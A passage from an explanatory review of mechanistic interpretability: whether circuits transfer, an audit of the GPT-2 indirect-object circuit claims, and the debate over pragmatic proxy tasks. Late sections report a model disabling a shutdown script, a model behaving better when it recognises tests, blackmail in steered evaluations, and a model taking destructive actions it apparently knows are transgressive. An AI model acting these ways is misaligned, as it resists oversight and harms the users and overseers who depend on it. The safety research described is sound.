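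The two ablations differ in size as well as in whether the features are shared. A prompt's own top 10% contains roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, several times more than the shared set, so ablating it would probably have done more damage anyway. Ablating random sets of the same size on each prompt would show how much of the effect comes from size alone. Even so, the shared features were clearly not enough to explain how the model chooses the name, and a graph could describe that choice correctly for one prompt but not for the next.

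### Comparing results across studies and model sizes

Rai and colleagues found many circuits that failed to transfer, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different circuits were mostly interchangeable. The studies differ in nearly every choice discussed here, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Rai and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts | Complexity, syntax or domain | How common the words are |
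| Search method | EAP-IG | Mainly ACDC |
| Circuit size | 5% of edges | About 3% to 31% of edges, depending on the model |
| Score | Share of the logit difference recovered | Share of right answers |
| Main test of transfer | Each direction separately, against the new prompts' own circuit | Average accuracy on the other sets of prompts |

The first row alone could explain the disagreement. A model probably doesn't need different steps to copy rare and common words, but it might need them to answer questions about the first and eighth items in a list.

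The search method could also contribute. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG on their own prompts and cut its circuits to the same size as ACDC's. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the EAP-IG circuits were right on 2% of prompts from their own set, compared with 88% for ACDC's. With five times as many edges, they reached 60%. Like ACDC's circuits, they showed no consistent advantage on their own set, so both methods led to the same verdict about word frequency. But a circuit this inaccurate can fail on new prompts for reasons unrelated to the model's mechanism. Rai and colleagues' circuits may have been better than these figures suggest, because a circuit can recover much of a logit difference without ranking the right token first. Running ACDC on their prompts, with their score and transfer rule, would show how many of the failures depend on the search method.

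These results are hard to extend to much larger models. In the Pythia models, the core of common edges kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy at 70 million parameters and 14% at 1.4 billion, while the circuits performed about as well on other bands as on their own. But these models differ in more than size. The 1B model has fewer layers and heads than the 410M model, and about an eighth as many edges. Li and Subramani studied models of up to 4 billion parameters, and acknowledge that the contrast between components and neurons might disappear in a model with more capacity.

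Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, but their indirect-object results all come from GPT-2 small. They tested the larger models on multiple-choice questions and, in Llama's case, subtraction. Llama got only 56 of the 1,000 subtraction problems in the test set wrong, and only 20 of those errors could be paired with a right answer of similar confidence. Testing whether a more accurate model's circuits reproduce its mistakes would require a much larger test set or harder problems.

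## A full audit of one claim: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a one-page checklist for authors of interpretability papers. The author fills in seven items:

1. Estimand: what am I measuring?
2. Which rung does my method reach?
3. Which rung does my claim need?
4. Is the method's rung at least as high as the claim's?
5. Which alternative explanations have I not ruled out?
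6. What did I vary to test robustness?
7. What does the result apply to, and not beyond?

Joshi and colleagues think a narrow claim with a stated scope contributes more than a broad claim that goes beyond its evidence. They don't want to discourage exploratory work or make papers harder to publish.

The indirect-object circuit is a good test case for the checklist because Wang and colleagues tested it in several ways and published the tests it failed. Some checklist items need correcting first. Item 1 covers only what the experiment measured, but the comparison also needs an estimand for what the claim implies. The author should write that estimand down at item 3, and the claim's rung should depend on it rather than on a verb such as "encodes".

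At item 2, the rung should depend on what the researcher reports, not on which technique they used. Patching and interchange interventions both give counterfactual evidence if the researcher reports the result for each prompt, and interventional evidence if they report only the average.

### Two statements about heads

Wang and colleagues write that name mover heads "copy the names they attend to" and that backup name movers "take on this role" when the name movers are disabled.

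| Item | Name movers "copy the names they attend to" | Backups "take on this role" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Fall in the average logit difference after path patching from each head to the output; how often the head's weights favour the name they receive | Other heads' direct effects on the output after mean ablation of the name movers |
| 2. Rung of the evidence | Intervention | Intervention |
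| 3. Rung of the claim | Intervention: what the head writes if its attention moves to another name | Intervention: what other heads do if the name movers fail |
| 4. Rung check | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Alternatives left open | The heads may copy other kinds of word too | Heads that opposed the answer may have stopped opposing it; the backups may respond to any change in the name movers, not just to failure |
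| 6. Robustness | 1,000 samples, compared with an average head | Separate look at the behaviour of all eight heads |
| 7. Scope | English first names of one token each | All three name movers ablated at once, on the original templates |

The pilot study's codebook puts verbs for what a head does on the third rung, so it would give "copy" a gap of one. But the statement describes how the head's output depends on where the head attends, not what happens in any single run, and an intervention can test that dependence.

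The best evidence for copying comes from the heads' weights. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, passed it through the weights that determine what a name mover writes, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test is slightly unrealistic because it simulates a head that gives all its attention to one name, while the name movers' average attention to the right name was 0.59, and because head 9.9 reads the stream after eight more layers have changed it.

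A claim matched to this evidence would read: "The weights of the three name movers turn a first name into a higher logit for that name, and disrupting their direct path to the output lowers the logit difference on these templates." To support the original wording, a researcher could force a name mover's attention onto a chosen name during an ordinary run and check that the head now raises that name's logit. This takes one extra run per prompt. Repeating the test with places and objects would show whether the heads copy names in particular.

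The statement about backup heads has more problems. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads that had an effect above 2% after the ablation and belonged to no other class, a rule they admit is arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and write both, one favours the subject, and one attends to the subject's second mention and writes against it. The negative name movers also opposed the right name less after the ablation, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it, so some of the compensation came from these heads.

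A safer claim is that after mean ablation of the name movers, the model keeps about 95% of its logit difference, partly because some later heads contribute more to it and partly because the negative name movers subtract less from it.

The word "backup" also suggests a response to failure. If that is right, a backup head should do little when the name movers are only slightly weaker than usual. A head that always counterbalances them should respond in proportion, even to a small change. A design from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) could distinguish the two. It swaps the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 between paired prompts at seven strengths, from a quarter of a full swap to four times that amount. Half a swap cancels the pair's signal, and a full swap reverses it. The design measures ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which the swap can affect, and ten in layer 8 or earlier, which it can't.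 With 300 prompt pairs at each strength, the experiment takes little compute in a model as small as GPT-2.

### Two statements about the circuit

Wang and colleagues also write that the 26 heads complete "the bulk of this task" and claim that the circuit "implements" a procedure that finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other.

| Item | Completes "the bulk of this task" | "Implements" the procedure |
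|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Average logit difference with the other heads mean-ablated | Average logit difference after patching the S-inhibition heads from altered prompts |
| 2. Rung of the evidence | Intervention | Intervention |
| 3. Rung of the claim | Intervention | Intervention, on every variable in the procedure |
| 4. Rung check | Pass | Pass, though most of the evidence concerns one variable |
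| 5. Alternatives left open | Smaller or overlapping circuits | Procedures that use a different intermediate variable |
| 6. Robustness | Knockouts of random sets, whole classes and sets found by search; comparison with a simpler circuit | Longer openings; an extra mention of either name |
| 7. Scope | 15 templates, averages from three-name prompts, MLPs left on | The same templates, with only the subject repeated |

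Wang and colleagues did much more than measure the circuit's 87% faithfulness. They also tested completeness, which means that the circuit and the full model should stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the gap

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. Their example is a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one gets perfect faithfulness. If the researcher then removes that circuit, nothing remains of the explanation but the model still works.

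The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

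Their third criterion, minimality, requires every part of the circuit to matter once some set of other parts is removed. Every part passed, but the smallest contributions were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The researchers also built a simpler circuit by leaving out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three other heads. This 13-head circuit was at least as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer the full circuit. The completeness test does, because the simpler circuit did clearly worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. Both circuits did about equally badly on the sets found by search.

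A different test can make an even smaller set look sufficient, and the number of heads needed also varies between trained models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses interchange interventions at the last token of the prompt. With a score threshold of 0.9, it finds that the smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. These three heads can redirect the answer because the rest of the model can still act on their signal, whereas a faithfulness test disables the other heads. At a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads from the candidates searched, while five models of the same design, trained from different random seeds, needed two or three.

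"The bulk" is a fair summary of 87%, but the claim should state its conditions: "On the 15 templates, with the other heads replaced by template averages and the MLPs left on, these 26 heads keep 87% of the average logit difference." Other replacement values may give a much lower figure. To claim that the circuit includes every head the model uses, a researcher should start with the set of heads that produced the 3.09 gap, remove it from the full model and repeat the path-patching search. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads this way, after removing the name movers.

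### Which variable the procedure uses

Read literally, the procedure of dropping the repeated name implies that the S-inhibition heads pass on which name is repeated. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the name signal from the position signal, and it can test this. The last two columns below show the expected answer if the heads pass on only the name or only the position, for a prompt where "Mary" is correct.

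| Patched signal | Average logit difference | Expected if only the name counts | Expected if only the position counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, same position | 3.55 | Mary | Mary |
| Same name, reversed position | −0.99 | Mary | John |
| Unrelated name, same position | 2.45 | No prediction | Mary |
| Unrelated name, reversed position | −1.96 | No prediction | John |
| Reversed name, same position | 1.77 | John | Mary |
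| Reversed name, reversed position | −3.16 | John | John |

A positive average favours "Mary". The position version gets all six signs right, while the name version gets two of its four predictions wrong. The name still has some influence, since reversing it alone halves the logit difference.

Results from earlier heads support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads from prompts with altered positions, the drop was at least 88% as large as the one from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the repeated name but kept the position, it was less than 8% as large. Adding words at the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal probably concerns the distance between the two mentions rather than the first one's position in the text.

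The statement about the procedure would then read "On these templates, the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, and the name movers favour the other name." The easiest way to strengthen it is to count, in the same six conditions, how many prompts produce the answer that the position version predicts. That would give an interchange intervention accuracy without any new patches, and would show whether there are many exceptions to the averages.

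Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps that even a high accuracy wouldn't close. They didn't have time to check in the weights how the duplicate token heads detect a repeat, or how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute.

All four statements pass the rung check, although papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate of rung gaps in the pilot study. Once estimands replace verbs, there is nothing to correct at items 1 to 4, and the remaining problems are at items 5 to 7: rival explanations, too few variations and missing conditions.

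### The case for judging methods by what they achieve

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, implies that this effort would be better spent elsewhere. The company's mechanistic interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely but was disappointed with the progress. Sparse autoencoders still leave large reconstruction errors, and self-repair makes causal experiments harder to interpret. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models that reason at length and act over many steps. The team thinks the field's successes came from partial understanding.

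The team proposes that researchers begin with a "North Star", a goal that would help artificial general intelligence go well, and measure their progress on a proxy task that has an objective result and can be done on current models. A proxy is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. The team also suggests trying simple methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and clarified the prompt. The model then always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

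Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how they examined the effects in scenarios designed to tempt the model and in longer audits.

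The team presents its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, as a warning. They report that they spent six months working on reconstruction error and sparsity and learned little about whether the features were useful, but learned more from proxy tasks. They had also expected probes built on sparse features to generalise better to new kinds of data, and this was mostly wrong.

Claims about understanding can also have proxy tasks, in the form of predictions that could fail. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the indirect object would make the model err more often, and errors rose sharply. When they repeated the subject instead, as a control, errors fell from 0.7% on the original prompts to 0.4%. These results do support the account, but only loosely, because the model still answered correctly about three-quarters of the time when both names were repeated, where the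 procedure, taken literally, should fail. They concede that people could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit.

Nanda and colleagues exclude GPT-2 small from the settings they recommend. They consider it so different from current models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. On this view, few people need the claim audited above, however careful the audit is.

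### Whether success on a proxy is enough

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. One of their examples is the sparse-feature probes, whose failure they consider predictable because the training data didn't determine which features should generalise. They also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

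The Sonnet example supports the reply. Nanda and colleagues mention that the vector may have contained concepts related to misalignment, and so caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this, but consider it important to check. They also report that, in the Anthropic researchers' experience, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. All of these vectors suppress talk about tests, but they lead to different conclusions about how the model would behave, so a researcher who stopped at the first one that worked could have reached the wrong conclusion.

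A pragmatist can answer that none of this requires a theory of identifiability. Google DeepMind's team already advises researchers to attack their own results, test on other distributions and replace a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. To check the rival explanation for Sonnet, someone could subtract the vector in situations the model represents as real. If misbehaviour rose there too, the subtraction itself would probably be causing it.

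The probes also give Joshi and colleagues only limited support, because their framework explains a failure that the pragmatists had already discovered by running the task. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "prospective validation remains future work". They have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance, or that it does so better than testing on more kinds of data.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong review that broadly supports the pragmatists' approach, objects that they never explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. Items 5 and 7 of the checklist would help, because a researcher who has written down the rival explanations and the range of inputs knows which changes should prompt a new test. Neither side has a good reason to skip those two items, so their real disagreement is about how much work to put into claims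 about mechanism that no practical decision depends on.

### Which uses need all seven items

Joshi and colleagues accept that the acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the use. They suggest that linearly mixed features are enough for classification, since a linear classifier can undo the mixing. Steering needs only the group of dimensions that carries the concept, but editing a piece of knowledge requires isolating each feature. They leave it to future experiments to find the weakest requirement that works in practice.

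| Use | What to check |
|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | Nothing yet, provided that someone tests the hypothesis before relying on it |
| Flagging inputs with a probe | Robustness and scope, on data like those in deployment |
| Changing behaviour by steering | The effect on behaviour, side effects, robustness and scope |
| Editing or deleting a component | The same, plus rival explanations of what the component does |
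| Telling other people why a model acted, or what it knew | All seven items |

The last use needs the most care because readers usually can't repeat the experiment and may base decisions about a model on the wording alone. A recent example is the system card for Mythos 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in June 2026. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. Anthropic adds that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

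"Is aware" could mean that researchers can tell from the model's activations whether an action breaks a rule, which is a claim of association. It could also mean that this information affects what the model does, which only an intervention can show. Under the first reading, the activations might instead reflect rule-breaking as a topic, as they might if the model were reading a story about someone else. Comparing the model's own actions with similar actions in a story would help rule this out. The claim's scope also matters, because a pattern found in a few striking cases might be absent from most others.

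Anthropic used both observation and intervention to assess an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked in the activations for unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppressed those representations to see whether the behaviour changed. They also used a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the same system card, warns that this tool may make things up, but says Anthropic treats consistent mentions of a concept across positions as solid evidence. Agreement across more positions makes a chance description less likely, but it is still only evidence of association.

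For Mythos 5, the claim of association would be that the model's activations during these actions contain information that marks the actions as transgressive. That would be enough for a developer who wants to use this signal as an alarm, if the signal also appears in new cases and rarely appears during harmless actions. A developer who hopes to prevent the actions by strengthening the signal needs to know that the signal affects them, and should first test this by changing it during such actions and seeing whether the model stops.
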